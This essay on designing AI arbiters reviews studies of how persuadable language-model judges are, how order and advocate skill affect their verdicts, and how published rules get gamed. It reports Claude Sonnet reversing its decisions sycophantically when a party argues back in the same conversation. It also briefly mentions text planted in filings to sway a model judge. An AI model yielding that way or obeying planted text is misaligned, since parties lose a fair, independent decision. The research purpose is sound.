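Before deployment, the arbiter should measure what an attack would cost. A good starting point is Selvam and colleagues' method, which calculates the smallest number of added votes that would have reversed each past case. The arbiter should run this test on both approvals and rejections, with every safeguard switched on, for attackers who reuse accounts and for those who attack once. Selvam and colleagues tested only the core formula, so their $30.50 figure doesn't cover X's full system. Nobody has published the cost of defeating that.

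Attackers will choose the decisions that are cheapest to reverse, so the arbiter should compare the cost of reversing those, not the average cost, with what a reversal would be worth to the party that wants it. If ten votes could reverse a decision worth thousands of dollars to someone, the arbiter should have a second random sample of judges confirm the result before it becomes final.

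## Weighing arguments without favouring the more skilful advocate

Drawing judges at random protects a decision from a packed vote, but it doesn't stop a party from winning just because it argues better than its opponent. A fair arbiter has to be open to persuasion, because hearing a party is pointless if nothing it says could change the result. But if the result depends on who argues better, it favours whoever can afford a better lawyer or AI model.

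### How much a better advocate helps

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much an advocate's skill changes the decisions of language models acting as judges. They used 15 appeal cases in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent suggests that competent lawyers could decide the case either way, so argument should matter a great deal in these cases.

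GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200. In each trial, the judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates. Suttle and Lillis ran 24,000 trials with 20 large and small models as judges, most of them at two reasoning settings.

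They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge that looked only at the merits should let each advocate win about half the time. Persuadability is the distance from that half. If two advocates meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ times, it is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

A judge that sides with the same advocate in 75 of 100 trials scores (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. The maximum is 0.5.

The judges' average scores across all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The large commercial models were among the steadier judges, but the stronger advocate still won 66% to 79% of the time in their most lopsided pairings. The averages are slightly too high because the measure counts any gap between two advocates as persuasion, including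 gaps due to chance. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04.

A low score isn't always a good sign. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest average at its minimal reasoning setting, but apparently only because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, its verdict changed in 58% of trials, about as often as if it had chosen at random.

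The researchers used another test to distinguish independent judgment from confusion. Each judge decided the case without seeing any arguments, then saw only an argument for the side it had rejected. GPT-5-nano changed its answer 82% of the time, while the large commercial models did so 7% to 19% of the time. The large models therefore seem to resist persuasion because they form their own view of the case.

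That resistance can depend on whether the argument comes as a reply to the model's own earlier decision. When it did, Claude Sonnet changed its answer in 55% or 66% of trials, depending on the reasoning setting, compared with 11% or 18% when it saw the argument afresh. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. An arbiter should therefore never let the losing party argue with a verdict in the same conversation. A request for reconsideration should go to a fresh session, together with the other side's response.

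### What sways a model judge

Suttle and Lillis tested the effect of order on the trials that matched GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o. Switching which side went first changed the winner in 11% to 18% of trials when the large commercial models were judging, and more often with most of the other judges. Some judges tended to favour the side that went first, and others the side that went second.

Some reversals happen by chance, since a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Suttle and Lillis compared the reversals with how consistently each model decided the cases without seeing any arguments, and concluded that order has a real effect. This is less clear for the most consistent models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its higher reasoning setting, gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree up to 15% of the time by chance. Swapping the order changed only 11% of its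 verdicts. Whether order or chance caused the reversal, the losing party has a fair complaint, because its arguments were the same both times.

It also matters why the better advocate wins. An advocate improves the decision by raising a point that the judge had missed, but not by phrasing the same points better. To separate these effects, Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocates argue against copies of themselves and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed copy won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, with win rates from 51% to 68%, though only one result was statistically significant on its own. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, gained more from the summary than GPT-5.1 did. Legal content therefore has some influence on these judges, but the experiments don't show how much of the remaining advantage comes from style.

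The number of points a side made had no consistent effect. The side that made more points won 59% of the time with Qwen3-8B, a small model, but only 43% with Gemini 3 Pro. The submissions were all short, averaging about four points, so we can infer very little from this about a party that files two thousand pages.

Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, barely better than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. Writing for a model may be a somewhat different skill from writing for a person, but two graduates who disagreed so often are weak evidence for this.

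These advocates were told to be honest and worked from the same agreed facts, whereas real parties may be dishonest and often dispute what happened. A skilled lawyer also chooses which evidence to file, which could increase the advantage. But skill should matter less in ordinary cases where one side is plainly right. Suttle and Lillis didn't put the same arguments to human judges, so their results don't show that models are easier to sway than people. The models are also at least about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. A filing may also contain text planted to sway a model judge directly, which an arbiter should treat as tampering, not argument.

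### How the AI Arbitrator handles each side's case

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator partly guards against skilful advocacy by having the parties check a neutral summary of the dispute before anyone decides it. It opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing, and it now takes commercial cases too. The association trained it on past construction awards and then refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*. Both parties must agree to use it, and the association's *AI Arbitration Explained* rules out complex cases, large claims and disputes that depend on witnesses.

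The American Arbitration Association describes the process as follows.

1. Each party files a position statement with its evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with each side's position, the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on it for the human arbitrator.
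4. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, then analyses them, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed, signs it and issues it.

A January 2026 update let respondents who bring a counterclaim file a reply supporting it, and the AI summarises that reply along with everything else.

The summaries should help a party whose statement makes good points but is badly written. Hiding the analysis and the draft award from the parties makes errors harder to catch, but it also prevents a party from persuading the model to abandon its draft, which Claude's behaviour suggests might be possible. The comments still leave some room for advocacy, since a good lawyer can present an argument as a correction.

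It is too early to say how well the system works. The association advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% and decisions 20% to 25% sooner, but these figures don't measure whether the stronger advocate wins less often. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) also reports that the AI Arbitrator had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. Any results from real awards therefore cover less than nine months.

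### Settlement aid or rehearsal room

The American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator applies the same reasoning as its AI Arbitrator, but for one party alone. The association's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* stresses that the two tools have different purposes, and describes the simulator as a tool for planning, assessing a case and preparing to settle. LawNext's *American Arbitration Association Launches Resolution Simulator, Expanding Its AI Arbitrator Tool* (2026) lists setting realistic expectations with clients and refining legal strategy among its uses. Setting realistic expectations should help people settle, but refining strategy looks more like rehearsal.

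The American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator may help less with settlement than it seems to. According to the association's *Resolution Simulator Overview*, the system takes a balanced view of the materials that one party submits for both sides. But a balanced reading can't supply what the user left out of the opponent's case. In Suttle and Lillis's most lopsided pairings, the better-written argument won about two thirds to four fifths of the time before large commercial judges, although neither advocate had better cases on average. If the simulator behaves similarly, a user who writes a weak version of the opponent's case may mistake an even dispute for a likely win and turn down a reasonable offer.

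Rehearsal can be useful to the arbiter when it leads a party to find a missing document or drop a hopeless claim. It is harmful when the party keeps the facts fixed and rewords its argument until the simulated result improves. Frequent users have the most to gain from this, because a contractor with fifty similar disputes, unlike a customer with one, can learn which wording works and reuse it. The advantage would be greater under final-offer arbitration, where a good prediction of the arbiter's view can decide the case.

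A joint simulation would keep most of the benefit. Each side would write its own case, and both would see the result before deciding whether to settle. Neither side would have to guess the other's arguments, and neither would get a private preview. If the association keeps selling the single-party version, it should at least tell both parties to a case that the tool exists.

### Choosing the model that decides

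Parties have long tried to bring their disputes before sympathetic judges, a practice known as forum shopping. A company may be able to do this once for all its customers by naming an AI arbiter in its standard contract. In the experiment that Kleros staff described for Wolters Kluwer, ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 of the 99 complaints against the cryptocurrency exchange. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, closer to the human jurors' results. At those rates, a company with 1,000 similar complaints would win about 110 more by naming ChatGPT instead of Claude in its terms of service.

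The Kleros staff suggest adapting the safeguards that parties already use for human arbitrators. An institution could keep a list of approved models, disclose the exact version used in each case, and let parties challenge a model with a known leaning.

They also recommend panels of several models, but a panel will cancel out individual leanings only if those leanings differ in direction. A panel could, for example, consist of ChatGPT 5.5 and the two versions of Claude in the experiment. The newer Claude ruled for the customer in five cases, and the older one did the same in four of them. Even if ChatGPT's three rulings for the customer all fell in cases where just one version of Claude agreed, a majority vote would have favoured the customer in only seven cases out of 99, half as many as the older Claude alone. So whoever chooses a panel's members can still influence its results.

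Neither party should choose the models that decide a dispute. The institution could draw them at random from its approved list after someone files, much as courts assign judges. It should also run every approved model on the same set of past cases and publish how often each one rules for companies and for customers. Those rates can't prove bias, but if a model's rates differ sharply from those of both the other models and experienced human arbitrators, the institution should explain why before keeping it on the list.

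Naming a particular model version in a contract also causes a problem when the developer withdraws it. Suttle and Lillis had to switch from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro partway through their research for this reason. If the contract doesn't say how to choose a replacement, each side will argue for the one that suits it.

### The award a Quebec court set aside

Some arbitrators may already be letting a model decide without the parties' knowledge. In the Quebec Superior Court case *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a care provider had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health agency for places it had kept available. Its contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the provider gave notice nearly three years after the agency refused to pay. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

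An arbitrator relied in his own reasoning on an article, three court decisions and an arbitration award, none of which existed. Nobody had direct evidence that he had used AI, but Justice Martin Sheehan concluded that he had probably delegated his authority to it and failed to check the result. On 22 April 2026, Sheehan set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind.

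The arbitrator's result may well have been defensible. Quebec courts can't overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong, and Sheehan rejected a separate argument that enforcing the 90-day limit violated public policy. He annulled the award because the parties didn't get the procedure they had agreed to. They had chosen a particular person to decide, and he reasoned that writing the reasons is part of deciding, since a judge often discovers a mistake only when trying to justify a first impression.

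The ruling doesn't ban AI, and Sheehan wrote that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI very little or only on a minor issue. A court should consider how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process, and how much it affected the award. Here, the invented authorities were central to the reasoning, so proper checking might have changed the arbitrator's mind.

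This test works well when an arbitrator is careless. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance without obvious signs such as invented citations. An arbitrator who lets a model decide and then checks its citations would leave far less evidence. The AI Arbitrator avoids part of the problem because its users agree in advance that a model will analyse the case and draft the award, but the human who signs the award still has to make the decision.

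Courts elsewhere may be less willing to intervene. David Horton, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award under US federal law. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a challenge to an award that an arbitrator had allegedly written with ChatGPT failed in December 2025 because the federal court lacked jurisdiction.

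Parties can also exploit the rule against delegation. It gives a party that loses on the merits a reason to search the award for signs of AI and demand a second hearing. The arbitrator's best protection is to keep a dated record of which filings and authorities they read and what they changed in the draft, and to disclose it only if a court asks.

### A working procedure

An AI arbiter should begin with equal limits on the length of submissions, including exhibits. If one party needs more space, the other should get the same extension. Equal limits prevent a party from overwhelming its opponent with material in a single case, but not from filing hundreds of separate ones. They also won't remove the advantage of skill, which was substantial even when every argument had to fit into 300 words.

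Next, the arbiter should restate both sides' cases in its own words, using the same structure for each. Each party can then correct errors in the restatement of its own case or restore missing points, within a short word limit. The arbiter decides from the corrected restatements and consults the original filings to check details. This should remove much of the style and keep the substance. However, Suttle and Lillis didn't test this method, and a restatement might carry over the better advocate's framing. Designers can check for this by having a strong and a weak advocate argue the same side, then comparing the verdicts with and without restatements.

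The arbiter may notice a good argument that a party has missed. The results for GPT-4o suggest that supplying such arguments would help weaker advocates most. But an arbiter that supplies them for only one side is acting as that side's advocate. It should look for missing arguments on both sides with equal care, and let both parties respond before it relies on any of them.

Several models from different developers should then separately judge the case twice each, with a different side presented first each time. Three models would produce six verdicts. If all six agree, the arbiter can adopt the result, subject to any human approval the parties have agreed on. Otherwise, a human should decide. The human should read both restatements and the main evidence before seeing the models' verdicts, because a 5–1 split could lead them to make up their mind before they start reading.

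With a single large commercial model, reversing the order would have sent 11% to 18% of Suttle and Lillis's trials to a human. Using three models would probably raise that share. But those trials involved very close cases and badly matched advocates, so an ordinary caseload should produce fewer disagreements. If there are still more than the humans can handle, the arbiter should take fewer cases rather than decide the contested ones by majority vote, which would defeat the purpose of the check.

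A more persuasive argument may persuade all the models, whichever side comes first, so their agreement doesn't show that advocacy made no difference. Humans should therefore also decide a random sample of the unanimous cases without seeing the verdicts, plus extra cases in which only one party had a lawyer. If they side with the unrepresented parties noticeably more often than the models do, the restatements aren't removing the advantage of skilful advocacy.

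## Deciding how much of the rules to publish

An arbiter that caps submissions, draws its judges at random and tests its own verdicts has to decide which of its rules the parties may read. Publishing a rule helps honest people comply with it, lets the losing side argue that the arbiter misapplied it, and lets outsiders check it for bias. But it also helps exploiters find weaknesses to target.

The US Federal Reserve is debating how much to disclose about its annual stress test, which estimates how large banks would perform under hypothetical economic conditions. Business groups sued over the secrecy of the framework, and in October 2025 the board voted 6 to 1 to seek comment on disclosing more, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. The proposal (Federal Reserve, 2025) invites comment on the models themselves and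 would write a fuller disclosure process into the rules. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, reports that Michael Barr, the governor who opposed the proposal, expects banks to move into riskier assets wherever the published models underestimate the risk. He also thinks public comment could make the models rigid. For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) mostly reused its 2025 models while it reviewed the comments, so his predictions remain largely untested.

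### What disclosure costs

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their smartphones, and they could earn money if an algorithm guessed that they were, say, high earners. Some were told more about the algorithm than others. Disclosure reduced the performance of ordinary algorithms by 23% on average.

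Publication reduced the performance of a second kind of algorithm by only about 8%. The researchers had paid people to change particular phone habits to learn how hard each one was to fake. Sending more texts, for example, was easier than receiving more calls. The algorithm gave less weight to the habits that were easy to fake. Phone habits are only loosely related to income and are fairly easy to change, so most arbiters should be able to find measures that remain more reliable after publication than these did.

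Björkegren and colleagues also cite a case from Colombia. After local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for a welfare programme, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. Ordinary applicants may not have known the formula, so the case is a warning about unequal disclosure as well as disclosure in general.

### When uncertainty reduces gaming

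An arbiter can also publish several possible rules and draw one of them at random after the parties have acted. Jeremy Bentham recommended something similar in 1830 for civil service exams, because candidates who don't know which part of the syllabus will come up have to learn all of it. Law schools faced no such uncertainty about their rankings, because U.S. News published the exact weights it used. Some schools cut their full-time enrolment to raise their median test scores or created jobs for their own graduates.

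*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) uses both examples to motivate a model of when uncertainty is worth having. In the model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. Some workers find task 1 easier and others find task 2 easier, but only the worker knows which is easier for them. The employer can't see effort, only a noisy measure of performance on each task, x₁ and x₂.

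Under a transparent contract, the worker knows how much the employer will pay for measured performance on each task. If both tasks pay the same, every worker does only the one they find easier. Paying more for the harder task would correct this, but the employer doesn't know which task each worker finds harder. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't help, because workers prefer the contract that pays more for the task they find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of transparent contracts of this simple type can get both kinds of worker to do some of each task.

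The opaque contract is a lottery that the employer commits to in advance. With equal probability, the worker's pay will be either

α + βx₁ + kβx₂ or α + βx₂ + kβx₁,

where α is a fixed sum, β sets the strength of the reward, and k, which is less than 1, makes one task count for less than the other. A worker who neglects a task may lose the draw, so doing some of both is a form of insurance.

How well this works depends on how much the worker dislikes risk. Suppose k is 0, β is 1, and the harder task takes 20% more effort. By the model's equations, a worker with a risk-aversion coefficient of 4 puts about 55% of the total effort into the easier task. That share rises to 71% with a coefficient of 1, and with 0.4 or less the worker takes the gamble of ignoring the harder task completely.

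The lottery also makes the worker's pay riskier, and the employer has to pay extra to compensate. The employer is more likely to gain overall if

- the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other,
- the worker is strongly averse to risk,
- the employer badly needs both tasks done, and
- the performance measures are accurate, or their errors tend to move together.

A transparent contract is better if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker is too comfortable with risk to do both tasks, or if uneven effort does the employer little harm.

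An arbiter could use the same idea by announcing five issues, then randomly choosing two to examine closely once both sides have filed. But it should be more reluctant than an employer to do so, because nobody compensates a party for the added risk, and a party that can't leave the procedure has to accept it. A customer with one case also bears the full risk, while a company with 500 can expect its luck to average out. The company will therefore behave like the worker with a coefficient of 0.4, and the lottery will discipline it less than the customer.

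Ederer and colleagues report that an employer does at least as well by choosing between the two formulas after seeing the results. An arbiter shouldn't do this, because the loser would have good reason to think the arbiter picked the formula to suit the winner.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study a similar kind of uncertainty in scoring systems. The system publishes a set of possible scoring rules that includes the real one, and a regulator limits how wide the set may be. Applicants who want to be certain of passing must satisfy every rule in the set. For instance, a firm might announce that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, so that candidates have to prepare for both. Results were best with some ambiguity, but less than the maximum. For any given scoring rule, widening the set can make it harder, but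 never easier, for qualified people to be certain of passing. Publishing how the score works and hiding only the pass mark, as many institutions do, had a limited effect.

### Three tests for a rule

*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that people can game published rules in far fewer situations than governments and companies claim. Decision makers rely on proxies, observable facts that stand in for what they want to know. A lender can't observe whether an applicant will repay, so it looks at past payments. Whether a proxy is safe to publish depends on three questions.

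- How closely does it track the true quality? A drug smuggler can stop buying last-minute plane tickets with cash and still smuggle drugs. The trick costs more if the business depends on such tickets, and a close proxy usually has a reason of that kind behind it.
- How easily can a party alter it? A firm that prefers tall people for stacking shelves can safely say so, because no applicant can grow in response. Publication also lets short applicants object that the lower shelves need stacking too.
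- Would altering it cause a wrong decision? Someone who learns that lenders value prompt payment, and starts paying on time, has become a better borrower.

Publication does harm only when the proxy is loose, a party can alter it cheaply, and the alteration leads to a wrong decision.

An arbiter for an online marketplace might have two rules. Under one, a seller must refund the delivery fee if the carrier's tracking record shows that a parcel arrived more than ten days late. The record measures lateness closely, and neither the buyer nor the seller can easily change it. Sellers can avoid refunds by posting parcels sooner, which is what the rule is meant to encourage. The arbiter should publish this rule in full, including the ten-day limit.

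Under the other rule, the arbiter asks for receipts only when a buyer claims more than $500 for damaged goods. The amount claimed is a poor guide to the real loss, and a buyer can easily change it. A buyer who lost $50 but claims $499 receives $449 too much. Because this rule fails on all three counts, the arbiter should preferably replace it, or at least keep the $500 threshold secret.

The argument is weaker for disputes than for lending or parole. Cofone and Strandburg point out that decision makers can get most of their data from third parties, and that a formula with many interacting factors is hard to game even for someone who knows the factors. But the parties to a dispute write their own submissions and choose their own exhibits, so they can easily alter much of what the arbiter sees. Complexity is also less of an obstacle to a party whose software can try hundreds of versions of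 a filing on a copy of the arbiter. An AI arbiter should therefore assume that every party has such software when it applies the tests to each rule.

Cofone and Strandburg are more persuasive when they argue that a decision maker may claim to fear gaming when it wants to hide a weak proxy, a biased one, or a lack of effort. Loose proxies are easy to game, so the excuse will often be true, and the worst-designed systems will have the best case for secrecy. An arbiter that wants to hide a rule should first have to show that it looked for a better one. The Kenyan results suggest that this search is worthwhile, since the redesigned algorithm avoided about two thirds of the loss from disclosure.

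### How a rule for equal treatment can backfire

Strategic classification is the study of scoring systems whose subjects change their data to get a better result. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) compares an ordinary classifier, designed only to be accurate, with one also designed to equalise results between two groups, for example by accepting a similar share of each. Neither may use a person's group when making a decision, because the law often forbids it. The paper shows that once people adapt, the equalising classifier can produce less equal results than the ordinary one. This effect, which the paper calls a fairness reversal, is a problem for any arbiter that promises to treat groups alike.

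For example, suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a grant. Their scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10, around an average of 60 for A and 50 for B. An ordinary classifier passes everyone who scores at least 60. An equalising classifier raises the pass mark to 70, which narrows the gap in pass rates by rejecting many people from A. If everyone can exaggerate their score by up to 15 points, a pass mark of 60 lets through anyone whose true score is at least 45, and a pass mark of 70 lets through anyone whose true score is at least 55.

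| Pass mark | A passes, honest | B passes, honest | Gap | A passes, exaggerating | B passes, exaggerating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (ordinary) | 50 | 16 | 34 | 93 | 69 | 24 |
| 70 (equalising) | 16 | 2 | 14 | 69 | 31 | 38 |

With honest scores, the equalising mark cuts the gap from 34 people to 14. With exaggerated scores, the gap is 38 under the equalising mark and 24 under the ordinary one. This is because the higher mark excludes many people from A who are just below it, and a small exaggeration lets them back in, even though nobody in A is better at exaggerating than anyone in B. If people could add only 5 points, the equalising mark would still give the smaller gap.

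Estornell and colleagues prove that, for a single score and under fairly mild assumptions about the two groups, a reversal occurs at some level of exaggeration if and only if the equalising pass mark is higher than the ordinary one. An arbiter that reduces a gap by admitting more of the disadvantaged group avoids this reversal.

They also ran simulations on data about reoffending, bar exam results and local crime rates. When the classifiers used many features, reversals were common in the exam and crime data but infrequent in the reoffending data. Because they simulated how people adapt in all three cases, the results show that real data can meet the conditions for a reversal, but not that real people have caused one.

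#### Publishing a list of possible fairness rules

*Partial Fairness Awareness* argues that when a system sets a different pass mark for each group, hiding the fairness rule hurts qualified people because they aim at the wrong mark. Suppose the usual mark is 60, but the system requires 65 from the advantaged group without announcing it. A qualified applicant from that group who works to reach 60 is rejected and has to make a second effort to reach 65. Some of this effort is real improvement, such as taking a training course, so secrecy can also discourage people from improving.

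As a compromise, the system publishes a list of fairness rules it might be using, such as equal acceptance rates or equal error rates, without revealing which one it uses. Applicants guess the rule, apply, see the decision, and update their guess. The researchers simulated up to 40 rounds of this on credit, income and diabetes data and on artificial financial transactions. The gap in acceptance rates was consistently smaller than with a fully public rule. The number of qualified people accepted rose over time and often matched or exceeded the number accepted with a fully public rule.

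But the benefit seems to depend on how slowly applicants learn. In one set of runs, the measure of qualified people accepted rose from 0.545 after 5 rounds to 0.573 after 40, while the gap between the groups widened from 0.170 to 0.188. When applicants learned faster, both figures were higher throughout. The paper also proves that applicants eventually become almost certain which rule applies. At that point, they would probably behave much as they would under a public rule.

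This limits how much secrecy can help an arbiter. Frequent parties see the most decisions, so a hidden rule gradually becomes known only to them. Secrecy can also hurt the arbiter directly. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In that setting, secrecy can multiply the proven upper limit on the decision maker's mistakes.

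### What to publish, what to delay and what to show only to an auditor

An arbiter's rules have four layers, and they carry different risks. The table applies them to the marketplace.

| Layer | Example | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Refunds should match the buyer's real loss | Everyone, from the start |
| Rule | The buyer must prove the damage; photos and receipts count as proof | Everyone, before anyone files |
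| Threshold | Parcels are late after ten days; claims above $500 need receipts | Everyone from the start if it passes the three tests; otherwise after the cases close |
| Detection signals | Several buyers submit copies of the same photo | An outside auditor; the public once the arbiter retires them |

People can't game a rule just by knowing its purpose. Cofone and Strandburg similarly argue that people can't change which outcome a decision maker has an algorithm predict, though they can argue about whether it is the right one. Knowing about a commitment to treat groups equally doesn't let people game the rules either. In the grant example, applicants exploited the pass mark and would have learned nothing useful from the commitment.

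The rule should be public because parties need to know it to comply and to prepare a case. That includes the burden of proof, which decided the $60 card dispute between Lemon and its customer. If the arbiter uses a scoring formula and publishing the exact weights would invite gaming, it can instead list the factors and say whether each one raises or lowers the score. Cofone and Strandburg note that banks and credit bureaus already disclose factors without weights.

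Thresholds need the most thought. The arbiter has to tell parties about any limit they must obey, such as a deadline or a maximum length, even if some of them will go right up to it. If a threshold only affects how closely the arbiter looks at a case, it can wait to publish the threshold until a batch of cases closes, so that the parties can check how it treated them. This works only if it then changes the threshold for the next batch.

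The arbiter can often do better by removing the sharp cut-off. Suppose the marketplace arbiter pays claims of up to $100 without a check. It checks a larger claim of c dollars with probability 1 − 100/c, and pays nothing if the receipts don't support the amount. It would check half of all $200 claims and 80% of $500 claims. A buyer who inflates a claim to c dollars has a 100/c chance of avoiding a check, so the inflated claim pays $100 on average, whatever its size. Under the old rule, a false claim could pay a guaranteed $500.

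The arbiter can publish this schedule in full. Nobody with a real loss above $100 can expect to gain by inflating it, even if they know the rule perfectly. As in Ederer and colleagues' lottery, the party knows the odds but not the draw. But the schedule requires many more checks, and an honest buyer who has lost the receipts could end up with nothing. The arbiter should accept other evidence from such buyers.

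Detection signals are the clues that make an arbiter suspect exploitation, and they usually fail all three tests. Copies of the same photo, for example, are only a rough sign that buyers are working together. A group can crop each copy differently in seconds, and if that hides the group, the arbiter will pay false claims. So the arbiter should keep its current signals confidential, but publish how often they lead to an inquiry and how often the inquiry clears the party. It should also replace the signals regularly and publish the old ones. Arguably, it should go further and let outsiders test the system, as X does with Community Notes.

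### Can anyone verify a secret criterion?

The obvious objection is that the parties can't verify that a hidden criterion is neutral. Even if the arbiter applies it evenly, a buyer who is told that a confidential system flagged the claim can't know whether the same system would have flagged the seller for similar conduct.

The objection rules out using hidden criteria to decide cases. A confidential signal should only lead the arbiter to look more closely. If it finds evidence of exploitation, it should show the party that evidence and decide the case on it alone. In the marketplace, the arbiter could ask all the buyers who sent the same photo for the original file. An honest buyer can supply it without knowing what prompted the request.

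Closer scrutiny is still a burden, and an arbiter could impose it mostly on one side. An outside auditor can check for this by submitting pairs of test cases that differ only in which party is the buyer and which is the seller, or in which groups the parties come from. If the arbiter flags one version much more often than the other, the auditor should report this publicly without naming the signal that triggered the flags.

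The auditor also needs to know that it is seeing the signals the arbiter actually used. Before each batch of cases, the arbiter can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its confidential settings file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. The auditor later compares the code with the file, and parties can do the same once the arbiter retires the signals and releases the file. For random checks, the arbiter can use public random numbers drawn after the claims are in, so that anyone can confirm that it didn't choose whom to check.

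With these measures, the parties can verify most of the procedure themselves, but they must still trust the auditor about the signals in current use. They have little reason to trust an auditor whom the arbiter alone selects and pays. Groups representing both sides, such as a consumer association and a sellers' association, should choose the auditor together. If they can't agree, the arbiter should stop using hidden signals, rely on published rules and random checks, and accept that it will miss some exploitation.

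## Telling exploitation from legitimate use of a rule

Random checks and confidential signals only help an arbiter choose which cases to examine. It still has to decide whether a party that kept to the wording of a rule was exploiting it or using it well. Tax and financial law have a long record of making this distinction, and an arbiter can learn as much from their mistakes as from their methods.

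### When form and substance come apart

The law professor Victor Fleischer studies regulatory arbitrage, in which parties restructure a deal to exploit a gap between its economic substance and how the rules treat it. In his abstract, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer*, he writes that they do so "without unduly altering the underlying economics of the deal".

*The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) gives an example from capital rules, which require financial institutions to hold a reserve against losses. Suppose a bank buys a share for $100 and the reserve costs another 1%, for a total of $101. A derivative contract that pays the same as the share also costs $100, but its reserve costs only 0.5%, for a total of $100.50. A bank that wants a billion dollars' worth of these shares can save $5 million by choosing the derivative, but it then holds a smaller reserve against the same risk.

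Ordinary price gaps close because traders buy the cheaper item and sell the more expensive one until the prices meet. Partnoy points out that trading can't close this gap, because the rule creates it. An arbiter therefore can't expect an exploit to disappear on its own, since everyone who learns of the gap has a reason to use it until somebody changes the rule.

*Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance* (Prebble and Prebble, 2010) describes a British land sale that shows the same thing in tax. A tax on development gains applied only above £50,000. Bowater wanted to sell a site to a company called Milton Pipes, so it first sold one-fifth shares of the site to five sister companies for £36,000 each. Each of them then sold its share to Milton Pipes for £52,000, a gain of £16,000. The gains totalled £80,000, but each company's gain was well below the threshold. Nobody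 had physically divided the land, and the same shareholders ultimately owned all the sellers. In 1988 the House of Lords nevertheless treated the sales as genuine, and Bowater escaped the tax.

Such a gap doesn't prove wrongdoing. The bank might prefer the derivative because it is easier to sell. Partnoy objects to automatically calling regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal", and would consider, among other things, whether the parties reasonably believed their transaction deserved the better treatment. He also notes that arbitrage is informative, since people rarely spend money to avoid a rule that costs them little.

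### Rules, standards and endless patching

A rule, such as the £50,000 threshold, fixes in advance what is allowed, while a standard, such as "Do not split a sale to escape the tax", states a purpose and leaves people to judge later how it applies.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares rules and standards by when someone works out what the law requires. The lawmaker does this once for a rule, before anyone acts, while a standard leaves the parties and the judge to do it in each case. Rules therefore suit conduct that recurs in much the same form, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied. Suppose a rule costs $50,000 to write and $10 per case to apply, while a standard costs nothing to write and $210 per case to apply. The rule becomes cheaper after 250 cases. If an AI arbiter cuts the cost of applying the standard to $30, the rule becomes cheaper only after 2,500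 cases. AI arbiters can therefore use standards much more often than courts do, although a standard that is cheap to apply can still leave parties unsure what they may do.

Kaplow treats the level of detail as separate from the choice between rules and standards, because both can be simple or complex. An arbiter that responds to each exploit with another clause makes its rulebook more detailed, but the rulebook still covers only what its writers have foreseen.

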